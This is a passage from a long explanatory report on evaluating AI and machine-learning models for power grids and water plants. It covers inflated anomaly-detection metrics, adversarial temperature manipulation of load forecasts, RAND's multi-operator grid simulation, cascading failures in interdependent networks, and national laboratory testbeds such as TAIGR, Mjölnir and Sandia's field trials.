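The inflation depends on the length of the attacks. If the recording had ten attacks of 100 steps instead, the random detector would have about a 63% chance of catching each one, and its adjusted score would be about 0.74. Catching long attacks is therefore the easiest way to get a high score, and SWaT has at least one. *SRLR* (2025) reports that attacks take up about 12% of SWaT's test data, or around 54,600 seconds. A single nine-hour attack would make up 59% of that time. A model that raised only one alarm in the four days, during that attack, would also score about 0.74, despite missing every other attack.

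*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021; presented at AAAI 2022) made the problem widely known. The paper proves that random scores can get close to a perfect F1 under point adjustment when attacks are long. In its experiments, random scores beat most of the leading methods of the time.

They also found that, even without point adjustment, published methods showed little or no improvement over an untrained neural network with random starting weights. This is arguably worse for the field than their other finding. Such a network outputs values close to zero, so the anomaly score, which is the difference between its output and the real readings, is roughly the size of the readings themselves. When an attack makes a sensor value jump, the score jumps too.

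Plain counting penalizes a model for not flagging some moments in SWaT that are labeled "attack" although the readings look normal. Kim and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise, PA%K, rather than a return to plain counting. It gives credit for the whole attack only if the model flags more than a chosen percentage of it. With a threshold of 20%, the random detector in the example above would have to flag more than 200 of the 1,000 steps. It flags about 10, so its score stays at 0.02.

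### What replaced point adjustment

Researchers have proposed many other scores. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay function* (Gim and Min, 2023) gives less credit for late detection, which makes sense for a plant where an alarm is of little use after the tank has overflowed. VUS-PR, which a recent anomaly detection benchmark recommends as its main score, measures precision and recall across all alarm thresholds and allows for some error in timing. Scores based on the ROC curve compare the rate of correct detections with the rate of false alarms.

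Most of the evidence that the new scores work came from the people who proposed them. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested the scores independently, using detectors with no skill, such as random noise. The main test used 250 recordings, and a score failed on a recording if a no-skill detector reached 90% of the best real detector's result. When Lyu ran one no-skill detector once, none of the new scores failed on more than 11% of the recordings.

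But researchers often run a model several times and report only the best result. When Lyu took the best of 41 no-skill attempts, the affiliation-F1 score failed on 98% of the recordings and the ROC version of VUS failed on 60%. VUS-PR failed on 8%, and PA%K on 7% to 14% depending on the threshold. The failure rates differ because attacks are rare in these data. A random detector's ROC score varies widely around one half, so with enough attempts one will look good. But its precision can't rise much above the share of time that attacks take up, however many times someone runs it.

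Lyu recommends using scores based on precision and recall and reporting the number of runs behind each result. This is good advice, though even VUS-PR failed on a quarter of the recordings in one of the other data sets. Lyu did not test SWaT and lists industrial control data as a next step, so the same percentages may not apply to water plants.

Researchers also still disagree on what should earn a detector a good score. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) reviews work by researchers who variously want at least one correct flag per anomaly, early detection, or few false alarms. A plant operator would have to decide which matters most, and the answer may differ between a slow leak and a tank that can overflow in minutes.

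### Small changes that mislead a load forecast

Tests on recorded data can also cover deliberately manipulated inputs. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) describes an attack on a neural network that forecast Swiss electricity demand. The attack changed only the temperatures the network received. The attacker did not need to know how the network worked inside, because they could estimate from its outputs how small changes in the inputs would affect the forecast, and then change the temperatures in the most harmful direction.

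The researchers tried to push the forecast up for 150 hours and down for the next 150. When they changed temperatures by no more than 1°F, the forecast moved by more than 500 megawatts at some time steps. With changes of up to 5°F, errors exceeded 1,200 megawatts. The altered temperatures looked similar to the real ones when plotted, so an operator might not have noticed the changes.

These are worst-case effects, and the attacker has to be able to tamper with the temperature data. An ordinary weather forecast may well be off by 1°F, but its errors would rarely all be in the worst direction. A companion paper, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019), found that similar attacks worked on all three forecasting models it tested. Attacks that lowered the forecast, which is the more dangerous direction, were usually more successful than those that raised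 it.

All the models had performed well on clean data, so a standard accuracy test would have passed them.

### What these tests are good for

Offline tests and simulations are still useful despite these problems, because they can be run on a scale that would be impossible on real equipment. Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran 13 versions and reference policies on 764 simulated weeks each, for a total of 9,932 runs. That would be about 190 years of grid operation if every run had lasted the full week, but many ended early in simulated blackouts, which harmed nobody.

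The tests are also repeatable. All 13 policies faced the same weeks, so the team could measure what each component contributed. Removing one optimization tool, for example, reduced completed weeks from 706 to 631. A small test can be misleading, however. The team compared two choices of which lines to keep disconnected, using ten weeks at a time. One choice led by 16.5 points in the first comparison and trailed by 4.2 in the second.

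Testing on hidden data can expose some of the models that score well only because their developers tuned them to the test. In the 2020 competition, one team's score fell by 10 points when the organizers used new weeks of data instead of the validation weeks.

The most important use of these tests is to reject bad models, because failing an easy test is much stronger evidence against a model than passing is in its favor. *SafePowerGraph* (2026) describes a benchmark for neural networks that estimate the state of a power grid. When energy prices moved away from the values in the training data, errors in one of the estimated quantities grew by up to five orders of magnitude. A utility that saw this result could reject the model without connecting it to a grid.

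Better testing is possible at fairly low cost. *Test And Validation Framework For Grid Data Analytics* (2026) proposes a draft framework for testing software such as congestion forecasts, which predict up to two days ahead where a local grid will be overloaded. It calls for in-depth validation and a rigorous statement of uncertainty instead of a single test on a limited set of inputs.

### Systems that don't react

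The main omission in these tests is that little outside the model reacts to what the model does, and more data or a better score would not fix this. In the 2020 grid competition, demand followed a series that the organizers had generated in advance. The agent also received complete information about the network, so the test did not show what it would do if a dead sensor reported zero. Each episode ended when the first consumer lost supply, so the test also did not show whether the agent would help or hinder operators trying to restore power.

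The SWaT recordings have a similar limit because the model's alarms can't change what happens in them. An operator can't close a valve in response to an alarm or become slower to believe alarms after a false one, and the attackers can't change their plan after the model detects them.

Some newer work has begun to address this problem. AI4REALNET includes human operators in some of its tests, but it uses a separate simulator for each sector, so a failure in the simulated power grid apparently doesn't affect the simulated trains. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) divides control of a simulated grid among several agents, because earlier work had mostly assumed a single agent.

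The researchers changed the temperatures that one load-forecasting model received. In a common-mode failure, several utilities would use the same false temperatures, and each might count on buying power from the others.

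## Simulations of many AI-assisted operators on one grid

When several operators share a grid, each one's decisions change the conditions the others face. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organization RAND, simulated this by giving AI to a growing number of operators on a model grid and measuring how well the whole system performed. The system settled near its best state when few operators had AI, but more runs fell into a much worse state when many did.

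### A game between generators and load aggregators

The simulation is a mathematical game with two types of player, adapted from a 2020 model by Wang and colleagues. Generators decide how much power to produce, and their costs rise faster than their output. Load aggregators, which supply groups of customers, decide how much demand to take on and benefit from higher consumption.

Every player also receives a penalty when supply and demand don't match, equal to the size of the gap multiplied by a large constant, λ. Suppose λ is 1,000, the aggregators take on 100 megawatts, customers outside the game use another 50, and the generators produce 145. Ignoring losses in the lines, the gap is 5 megawatts, and every player loses 5,000 points, including players who did nothing to cause it.

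Tapia and colleagues measure the whole grid's performance with a shared welfare function, which is the sum of the aggregators' benefits minus the generators' costs and the mismatch penalty, counted once. If one player changes its action and the others don't, its own payoff and the shared welfare change by the same amount. A player who improves its own payoff therefore also improves the grid's performance, so a bad outcome in this game comes from poor choices or poor coordination rather than from a conflict of interest.

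At each step of the game, the program disconnects some random players from the communications network and picks one random player to reconsider its action. Everyone else repeats their last action, and so does the chosen player if it is disconnected.

A player who can reconsider chooses by a SoftMax rule, which favors better actions but leaves some chance of picking a worse one. The probability of choosing action *a* is

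exp(T × payoff of *a*) / sum of exp(T × payoff) over all available actions.

The higher T is, the more strongly the player favors the best action. Suppose three actions would pay 10, 9 and 5 points. If T is 1, the player picks the best action about 73% of the time, the second-best 27% and the worst 0.5%, or about five times in 1,000 moves. If T is 2, the figures are about 88%, 12% and 0.004%.

AI-assisted players can weigh every possible action, while players without AI consider only actions close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues reason that people can't evaluate every option accurately and may want to avoid large changes. For example, the operator of a generator producing 100 megawatts might consider only outputs from 95 to 105 without AI, but the full range from zero to 200 with it.

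They also tested three other advantages that AI might give an operator. The operator could act more often, be half as likely to lose its connection, or have a higher T and so pick the best action more reliably.

For each advantage, the researchers ran the game with 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 adopters of each type. They also tried six adopters among the generators alone and six among the aggregators alone. They ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps, making 1,400 runs across the four advantages.

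### More adopters, less stability

The results below are for the first advantage, the ability to weigh every action. The best possible score is near zero.

| Setting | What happened | Average or typical final score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 adopter of each type | Slow, steady rise toward the best state | About −15,000 |
| 3 of each type | Faster rise, then mostly stable | About −16,000 |
| More adopters | Fastest rise, but a growing number of runs later fell | About −4.5 million for runs that fell |
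| AI-assisted players restricted to nearby actions | Stable | About −970,000 |

The lower state was very hard to leave. A few of the researchers' baseline runs recovered after beginning to fall, but none that reached −4.5 million returned to the best state.

Tapia and colleagues attribute the falls to rare but large mistakes. An AI-assisted player can move from one end of its range to the other in a single step, so a bad action picked by chance creates a large mismatch. The next player may be unable to correct it, because a generator can only partly make up for an aggregator's mistake, its own limits may be too tight, or it may also choose badly. A player without AI can make only a small mistake, which the next player can usually correct. Players without AI therefore act as a buffer, which shrinks as more players use AI.

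Another possible reason is that a longer menu contains more bad actions, and their small probabilities under the SoftMax rule add up. If the menu in the earlier example had 100 actions paying 5 points instead of just one, a player with a T of 1 would pick one of them about a third of the time.

Restricting the AI-assisted players to nearby actions, but keeping their other advantages, prevented the falls to −4.5 million. However, the runs settled at −970,000, about 60 times as far from zero as the result with three adopters of each type and the full range of actions. The researchers suggest that allowing a wider but still limited range might work better.

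### How much weight the RAND result can bear

The finding depends heavily on what "AI" means in the model. An AI-assisted player has more actions to choose from but is no better at choosing among them. A utility buying an optimization tool would expect it to choose well almost every time, and could also program it to reject large jumps. In the example with 100 bad actions, raising T from 1 to 2 would cut the chance of picking one of them from 33% to 0.4%. Tapia and colleagues tested a higher T, more frequent actions and fewer lost connections, and none of these caused the effect. But they changed one advantage at a time, so their results don't settle whether operators with both the full set of actions and better judgment would destabilize the grid.

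The RAND team couldn't fully replicate the original model by Wang and colleagues. Both teams found the stable state far below zero, but only the RAND team found a better one near zero, possibly because its version used different starting conditions or parameters. If so, those differences also explain the fall from the better state.

One of their interpretations is that the lower state is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing its action alone, and that the gap between the two states is the score lost by having no central coordinator. This can't be the whole explanation, because the highest-scoring state is also an equilibrium. Each player's payoff moves with the shared score, so no player can gain by leaving that state. A full explanation would have to show why large mistakes knock the system out of it so easily.

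The number of adopters at which problems start is also unclear. One passage of the working paper describes a panel of its main figure as showing three adopters of each type, while another describes the same panel as showing six. The labels in the appendix vary too, and the paper doesn't give the total number of operators. This makes it hard to check the paper's conclusion that the grid reaches its best state only when AI-assisted operators are in the minority.

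RAND had not formally edited or peer reviewed the working paper, although reviewers for a 2024 conference had commented on the work. Tapia and colleagues call it exploratory and limit their findings to one algorithm and one model. The model doesn't include overloaded lines or failing substations, so it can't simulate a cascading failure. A score of −4.5 million indicates that the grid is badly coordinated, but it doesn't translate into a number of customers without power.

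RAND is more confident in a plain-language article about its research on AI and the grid. It attributes the decline partly to operators without AI who "struggled to make sense" of the AI-assisted operators' moves. But no player in the model gets confused. Players without AI know the exact payoff of each nearby action, and they keep the system stable.

Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, or using AI only in positions where a bad output can't do disproportionate harm. Limiting how far an automated system can move in one step is a sensible precaution even if their result is wrong. The simulation is much weaker evidence for any particular limit on the number of operators using AI.

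### When two networks depend on each other

In the RAND model, communications fail at random, regardless of the state of the grid. On a real grid the two depend on each other, because communications equipment needs electricity and operators need communications to control the grid. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009, published 2010) worked out how failures can cascade between networks that depend on each other in this way. Their paper, *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, became the standard reference for this kind of model.

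The model has two networks with the same number of nodes, for example power stations in one and computers in the other. Each power station is paired with one computer, and the two depend on each other. A node works only if it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network.

If some power stations fail at random, the computers that depend on them fail too, and the computer network may break into pieces. Computers outside the largest piece stop working, which causes more power stations to fail and may split the power network further. Failures continue in both networks until no more stations or computers are lost.

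Let *k* be the average number of links per node within a network, *p* the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, and *P* the share still working at the end. For a single network with random links,

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*)).

The term e^(−*kP*) is the chance that a node has no link to the main cluster. In the case of two dependent networks, a node needs a link to the main cluster in both, and the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues reduce to

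*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))².

A single network keeps a main cluster as long as *p* is above 1/*k*. With four links per node, it fragments only when 75% of its nodes are lost. For two dependent networks the threshold is 2.4554/*k*, so with four links they fragment when about 39% are lost. Solving the two equations for four links per node gives these results:

| Nodes lost at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two dependent networks |
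|---|---|---|
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | Almost none |

The single network declines gradually. In the dependent pair, about 31% of nodes still work at the threshold, but slightly more initial damage destroys nearly all of them. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, also contrasts the abrupt collapse of interdependent networks with the continuous decline of isolated ones. An evaluator who removed 40% of the nodes from each network separately would find more than half of each still working, and would have no warning of what happens when the networks are connected.

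Buldyrev and colleagues also found that, for the same average number of links, networks that depend on each other are more fragile when their links are more unevenly distributed. The reverse is true of random failures in a single network, where hubs, the few nodes with many links, help the network survive. When two networks depend on each other, a hub in one can fail because it depends on a poorly connected node in the other that has failed.

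### Adding power flows and a control center

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a more realistic grid model in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*. They objected that failures on a power grid can spread beyond neighboring nodes. The power from a failed line can overload another line hundreds of miles away, as happened in the 1996 blackout in the western United States.

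They also objected that Buldyrev and colleagues had included the harm from connecting the networks but not the benefit. Utilities connect a grid to a communications network so that a control center can detect an overload and relieve it before it spreads.

Korkali and colleagues simulated the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines. Real control networks tend to follow the geography of the equipment, so they built the communications network by copying the grid's layout and randomly rewiring 10% of the links. After a random failure, the simulator recalculated the power flows. Once per simulated minute, the control center collected measurements from every node it could still reach and calculated the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve the overloads. Lines that stayed overloaded could then disconnect, and the process continued for up to 30 simulated minutes.

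The researchers varied the share of grid nodes connected to the communications network and tried three assumptions about how failures spread between the two.

| Version | When a grid node loses power | When a communications node fails | Effect of more connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Communications keep working | Does not arise from the power failure | Grid becomes more robust |
| Intermediate | The local communications node may fail, with a probability equal to the share of local demand lost | The control center loses sight and control of that location, but the power equipment keeps running | Grid becomes more robust |
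| Vulnerable | Same as intermediate | Local generators and customers are also cut off immediately | Grid becomes less robust |

These results are for an initial loss of 5% of the nodes. Robustness here means the probability that the grid still serves at least half its demand at the end. The researchers estimated it from 1,000 random failures at each setting.

They consider the vulnerable version unrealistic, because utilities put batteries on control equipment and design the grid to keep running without that equipment. They add that communications failures reportedly slowed the restoration of power after Italy's 2003 blackout, which is different from spreading the outage. But they don't assume that every sector is as well protected, and they recommend batteries for traffic signals on important routes, because the signals would otherwise fail along with the grid.

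The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. When Korkali and colleagues assumed, as Buldyrev and colleagues had, that power equipment stops as soon as its communications fail, more coupling made things worse in their model too. For an evaluator, much of the dispute therefore depends on what a device does when it loses contact with the control center. A battery controller might hold its last setting, switch to a simple local rule or shut down. Engineers can test this on a bench with real equipment, without simulating a national grid.

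A middle level of connection may also be useful. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) models two linked power grids rather than a grid and its communications. Adding some links reduced the chance of a large cascade in one grid by 70%, because the neighboring grid could absorb extra load. Too many links were harmful, because the neighbor could also pass on its own overloads. In each version of Korkali and colleagues' model, however, the best choice was either no connections or all of them.

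The benefit that Korkali and colleagues found depends on a control center that receives accurate measurements from every node it can reach and always calculates the best response. A learned controller with an inaccurate estimate of the grid's state could cut demand in the wrong place, and more connections would let it do so at more locations. The RAND simulation has fallible operators but, unlike the Polish simulation, no power lines. Korkali and colleagues published their code, so another team could replace the controller with a learned one and measure how well it must perform for the connections to be worth having.

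### Too many combinations to try

Even with a good simulator, nobody can test every combination of failures. Roy and Hylviu (2026), in *A Machine-Learning Surrogate for Component Criticality Ranking in Interdependent Power–Communication Networks*, used a standard test grid with 446 components, including communications equipment. There are about 1.6 billion ways for four of them to fail together. Their main data set included 2,000 of these combinations, samples of two- and three-component failures, and every single-component failure.

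They trained a narrow model to predict how much damage a given combination would do, so that the slower simulator only has to check the worst candidates. The model was about 158 times faster than the simulator, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.849 with the simulator's (1 would be perfect agreement). Removing the information on links between the power and communications equipment lowered the correlation to 0.799, while removing the information on the general layout lowered it only to 0.813. This supports the idea that an evaluator who looks at each network separately will miss some of the most damaging combinations.

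But the model was much weaker at finding the worst cases. Of the combinations it placed in the most damaging 5%, only 36.5% belonged there according to the simulator. The simulator ranked one measuring device fourth in importance, but the model ranked it 247th because the device had no links in the layout used for prediction. Roy and Hylviu recommend the model for broad screening and the simulator for checking important decisions. A utility that skipped the simulator check would be relying on another narrow model with a serious weakness.

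Other researchers are adding more kinds of infrastructure to their models. *Predicting Cascade Failures in Interdependent Urban Infrastructure Networks* (Tang, Piao and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts how an initial failure spreads among power, roads, communications and buildings. It identifies failed nodes more accurately than earlier methods. It starts from a set of damaged nodes, though, so it doesn't address whether an AI controller would have caused or prevented the damage.

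### Devices that act in step

AI can also connect parts of a grid through millions of small decisions by customers' devices. If every home has software that runs devices when electricity is cheap, they may all switch on in the same hour and create a new peak in demand.

Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, illustrate the problem with two households that each want to run a 5-kilowatt appliance for ten hours at the same time. If both do, demand pushes up the price and each pays $500. If one moves to the other half of the day, each pays $250, but the one that moves also bears an inconvenience valued at $300. The total cost, including the inconvenience, falls from $1,000 to $800, but the household that moves is $50 worse off, so neither wants to move.

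The researchers then let software agents learn schedules for several appliances by trial and error, and compared these schedules with the best one a central planner could calculate. Over 130 test days with six agents, the highest cost was more than double the highest under central planning. Unlike in the RAND game, each agent could do well for itself by making the group worse off, without any agent malfunctioning.

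Perera and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They gave agents an extra reward, based only on total demand and prices, for schedules that raised their own costs but lowered prices for everyone. The agents learned to take turns, and their costs fell by about 25% in one version of a simplified two-player game. Households whose agents lacked the extra reward sometimes gained more than those whose agents had it, which could slow adoption. The researchers say the method still needs testing on more complex cases.

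Shifting demand automatically doesn't always produce a new peak. RAND researchers modeled a bitterly cold week in Europe. According to RAND's article, AI that moves electricity use to cheaper hours improved reserves and prevented sharp fluctuations in demand, but had little effect on prices. AI that reduces heating and cooling in large buildings more than doubled reserves and cut average costs by about 10%.

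The design of the shared signal probably matters a great deal. *Capacity-constrained demand response in smart grids using deep reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a learned system that sets hourly incentives for households while accounting for the grid's capacity. In simulations, it smoothed demand without creating a rebound peak. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), agents that manage buildings with batteries learn to respect a common limit on electricity from the grid. But that limit applies to average use, so buildings could meet it over a week and still overload a transformer one evening.

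Trading software could cause similar problems in electricity markets. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes scenarios in which trading agents on a smart grid follow one another and make prices volatile, or learn to keep prices high without explicit agreement. The scenarios come from reasoning based on earlier research, so they can help an evaluator decide what to simulate, but they don't estimate how likely the problems are.

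The most detailed recent analysis of machines synchronizing concerns AI as a load on the grid rather than as a controller. When a data center trains a large model, its processors alternate every few seconds between heavy computing and waiting for data, so their power use rises and falls. Le Roux Tardif (2026), in *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?*, asks whether many such jobs under one power limit could start to rise and fall together. As with forecast errors, independent swings partly cancel, so 100 jobs that each swing by 1 megawatt typically produce a total swing of about 10 megawatts, compared with 100 megawatts if they move together.

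The jobs can influence one another because the data center slows its processors when total demand gets too high. Le Roux Tardif's mathematical model predicts that a prompt response pushes the jobs' peaks apart, while a response more than half a cycle late (over two seconds for jobs with a four-second cycle) pulls them together. Even with a prompt response, jobs with almost identical cycles can lock into several synchronized groups, so faster control can't replace the protection that variety among the jobs provides.

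In some of the simulations, jobs that had synchronized stayed synchronized even after conditions returned to a normally safe level. A test that started with unsynchronized jobs and caused no disturbance would miss this. Le Roux Tardif used no measurements from a real data center, but proposed a simple first check of running two training jobs under one power limit and measuring whether their peaks move apart or together.

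## Government testbeds for AI in power systems

Simulations leave out the real relays, inverters and data links that AI has to work with, and few utilities have a separate grid for experiments. The US Department of Energy's national laboratories have suitable equipment, and since 2025 several have started programs to test AI for power systems. Most of these programs focus on cyberattacks. The fullest public account of a test in ordinary operation describes a voltage controller that Sandia National Laboratories moved from simulation to two sites in Texas.

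### Idaho's test grid

Idaho National Laboratory (INL) launched Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR) in 2025. *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025) describes the first workshop, a two-day meeting of utilities, vendors, federal regulators and academics. The vendors and manufacturers were eager to bring AI tools to market, but many acknowledged that there was no systematic way to evaluate the risks.

The admission is credible because vendors had little to gain from making it. But the article gives no numbers, and it comes from INL, which set up TAIGR to fill the gap. The admission also does not mean that vendors sell untested tools. A vendor may have carefully measured a forecasting tool's accuracy and still have no agreed way to test what the tool does when a substation stops sending data.

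After the workshop, INL and industry partners started AMARANTH (Artificial Intelligence Management and Research for Advanced Networked Testbed Hub), with funding from the Department of Energy. Researchers will look for weaknesses in a system's data, design and implementation. Patience Yockey, a data scientist at INL, says they want to ensure that people can trust AI to "help produce consistent power under any conditions," which is a much broader goal than resisting attacks.

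INL's main asset is a full-scale test grid that can handle up to 138 kilovolts, a common voltage on transmission lines. Engineers can stress equipment there without cutting off power to customers. They could test protective relays, for example. According to Huffman, some relays already contain AI features that automate certain controls. As of August 2025, however, TAIGR's working groups still had to develop the test procedures.

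INL modeled TAIGR on CyTRICS, a federal program that examines industrial control systems for security flaws. This approach suits some AI problems better than others. A manufacturer can patch a hard-coded password once a tester finds it, but a forecasting model's weakness in cold weather isn't in any one line of code. Retraining may reduce that weakness but create another, so testers would have to repeat the whole evaluation after each update.

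### Mjölnir and Stormbreaker

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory runs the other two facilities with CESER, the Department of Energy's office for cybersecurity and emergency response. They launched one of them, Mjölnir, in April 2026 to test models used in energy operations, planning and grid management. According to CESER (2026), users upload a model and run adversarial tests, which imitate attempts to manipulate the model or extract private data from it. The results indicate how vulnerable the model is and how it compares with others. The comparison could help a utility choose between two load forecasting models that have the same average error but react very differently to false temperature data.

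Uploading a model also separates it from the equipment and people around it. The test can measure how far a false reading moves the forecast, but not whether an operator would notice. A utility that buys a relay with a built-in model may have no file to upload, and would then depend on the manufacturer to run the test.

Stormbreaker, which followed in July 2026, extends Mjölnir to large language models and AI agents, which are beginning to enter control rooms. It tests them in power systems and operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. CESER (2026) describes two methods:

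- In configuration transfer, the evaluator changes one or more parts of the setup, such as the instructions, the tools or the environment, and measures the effect. Ordinary benchmarks usually change only the model.
- In limit discovery, the evaluator makes a scenario progressively harder until the model fails.

Limit discovery would be just as useful for narrow models. An evaluator could start with a cold snap, then disable a temperature sensor, a data link and a power plant in turn, and record the point at which a forecast becomes useless. An operator would learn more from this than from a pass mark. But CESER presents Stormbreaker mainly as a way to learn how well AI can help defend or attack infrastructure.

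### Resisting an attack and coping with bad weather

A model can resist attacks and still fail in an ordinary emergency. Suppose a forecast of peak demand depends on 24 hourly temperatures, and an error of 1°F in any one of them moves the forecast by 20 megawatts. An attacker who can change each temperature by 1°F will push them all in the same direction and move the forecast by 480 megawatts.

An adversarial test is designed to find the worst case, but attackers have to keep their changes small to avoid notice. Errors in weather forecasts can be larger. If a cold front arrives early and the temperatures supplied to the model are 10°F too warm all day, the demand forecast will be 4,800 megawatts too low. A test limited to changes of 1°F would never include this case.

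Some defenses against attacks also help with faulty sensors. A filter that discards implausible readings can stop a crude attack and catch a dead sensor that transmits zero. But in record cold, the same filter might discard true readings because they fall outside its training data. An evaluator who tested the filter only against attacks would find that it helps and miss this failure.

The federal program behind much of this work focuses on security by design. CESER's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* sets out three aims: defending energy systems against attackers who use AI, using AI to improve defense, and protecting the AI itself. The second aim includes keeping energy systems running after a successful attack, so some of the resulting tools may also help in a storm.

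Other laboratories have the same emphasis. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes a project called STAISYS, which will place AI in emulated energy systems and simulate attacks on them. The researchers plan to run enough experiments to estimate the effects of each type of attack statistically and quantify the uncertainty. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Security of Artificial Intelligence* describes a cyber range, an isolated environment where researchers can attack AI models safely. The laboratory is also a partner in a project on AI that detects and counters attacks on groups of solar inverters and similar devices. Hardware-in-the-loop tests are planned for the project's second phase.

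At least one effort has a wider scope. In July, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) announced that it and Amazon Web Services will evaluate AI tools meant to help grid operators handle emergencies and rapid changes in supply and demand, as well as threats.

### From a simulator to Lubbock

Sandia's voltage controller is a distributed energy resource management system (DERMS), which is software that coordinates solar panels, batteries and other small power sources. Utilities traditionally control voltage with capacitor banks and line regulators, which switch mechanically. Sandia's system instead uses inverters that are already on the grid and can adjust voltage more smoothly. The system forecasts changes in demand and available power, and AI helps it choose settings for many devices at once in near real time.

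Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady*, a news release from July 2026, describes a sequence of four tests:

1. The team built the controller and tested it entirely in simulation.

2. At Sandia's Distributed Energy Technologies Laboratory, the researchers connected the controller to commercial inverters and other real devices, while a real-time simulator supplied the rest of the grid. Engineers call this power hardware-in-the-loop testing, because real power flows through the devices. An amplifier typically applies the simulated voltage to an inverter, and measurements of the inverter's current go back into the simulation, so each affects the other. The researchers varied the simulated grid quickly, and the controller had to keep updating its settings.

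3. At Sandia's wind-energy test site in Lubbock, Texas, they connected the controller to operating equipment and observed it as conditions changed.

4. They then installed it on a microgrid at Texas Tech University, also in Lubbock. A microgrid is a small power system that can disconnect from the main grid and run on its own. This one includes a data center, and the controller coordinated devices to keep its voltage steady.

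The hardware test let the team check whether the controller still worked when messages arrived late or data links slowed down, which the simulation had left out. Rachid Darbali-Zamora, a Sandia engineer, says simulations capture how a grid behaves but not what happens when software exchanges data with real equipment.

Late messages can make a correct decision harmful. Suppose strong sunshine raises the voltage to 5% above normal, and the controller tells the inverters to lower it by 4 percentage points. Before the message arrives, a cloud cuts solar output and the voltage falls by 4 points. The inverters then carry out the old instruction, which takes the voltage to 3% below normal. A simulation that assumes messages arrive instantly would miss this failure.

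Sandia doesn't report how long the delays were, how many the controller could tolerate, or whether the team had to change the software because of them. The case is good evidence that a hardware test can cover faults a simulation misses, but it doesn't document a specific fault that the hardware exposed.

### What the field test measured

In the field, the team ran the system for one full day with the controller and one without it. Voltage at the site typically runs about 5% above normal. The controller brought the voltage closer to the target, and Darbali-Zamora says the improvement is visible when the two days' graphs are side by side. The release includes neither the graphs nor any measurements of the improvement.

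One day with the controller on and one day with it off make a weak comparison, because solar output and electricity demand can differ a lot between two days and both affect voltage. The team could have chosen at random whether to switch the controller on each day for a month, then compared the two groups of days. It could also have reported how often the voltage left its permitted range, which matters more to sensitive equipment than the average.

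The design also can't show what AI contributed, because it compared AI only with having no controller. Conventional software can coordinate voltage too. Washington State University's *Field demonstration of networked microgrid distributed control technologies* describes a test on the working distribution system in Chattanooga, Tennessee, where several microgrid controllers jointly managed voltage using a consensus algorithm, exchanging information until they reached a common decision. Comparing AI with such software would have been more informative, especially since conventional methods did well in the simulated grid competitions.

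The published evidence from the demonstrations shows that the AI controller ran on real equipment at two sites and apparently improved the voltage on one day. That doesn't support one Sandia researcher's claim that the demonstrations "prove that AI can meaningfully improve" how microgrids operate. The site also operated normally on the day the controller was off, although a planned shutdown is much easier to handle than losing the controller during a disturbance.

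Work of this kind is normally published in more detail. Sandia issued a public technical report on an earlier voltage-control project, *Optimal Distribution System Voltage Regulation using State Estimation and DER Grid-Support Functions* (Johnson, Summers and colleagues, including Darbali-Zamora, 2020). A journal article, *Voltage Regulation Performance Evaluation of Distributed Energy Resource Management*, evaluates a conventional DERMS using real controllers, physical power hardware and a model of a real utility's network. A paper on the Lubbock tests may still be published.

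### A fast relay and a misleading display

Sandia is also testing an AI-based protective relay at an electric utility in New Mexico. The relay looks for traveling waves, the brief electrical pulses that a fault sends along a line. It runs in parallel with the existing protection so that engineers can compare the two, similar to shadow mode. Sandia National Laboratories' *FY25 Electric Grid Security (EGS) Annual Report* (2026) puts the relay's operating time at about 1.4 milliseconds, around 100 times faster, and says this is fast enough to make a fault much less likely to start a wildfire.

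A relay must be accurate as well as fast. The annual report doesn't state how many faults the relay has encountered, how many it missed or how often it would have disconnected a healthy line. A trial on one utility's lines may take years to provide those figures. Even if the relay detected ten faults in a row, its true miss rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

In another Sandia study, researchers showed grid operators at several utilities the same uncertain data in different visual forms and asked whether they would shut off power to prevent wildfires. The operators' decisions changed with the presentation. An advisory model could therefore pass every test on a platform like Mjölnir and still lead to bad decisions because of how it displays its output.

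### Access, secrecy and voluntary testing

| Facility | Who may use it | Is use voluntary? | Are results public? | Does it reproduce coupling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAIGR and AMARANTH | Equipment owners and vendors | Yes | INL promises a transparent method but doesn't mention publishing results | It has a full-scale power grid, with no stated link to other infrastructure |
| Mjölnir | Utilities, grid operators, vendors, laboratories and other qualified organizations | Apparently, since users upload their own models | CESER mentions no plan to publish | CESER describes tests of individual models |
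| Stormbreaker | A similar range of organizations, which apply by email | Apparently | CESER mentions no plan to publish | The evaluator can vary the environment, but CESER doesn't mention linked failures |
| Sandia's laboratory and the Lubbock sites | Sandia's researchers and their partners | Yes | Only a general description of the voltage tests | Partly: real devices, data links and a data center |

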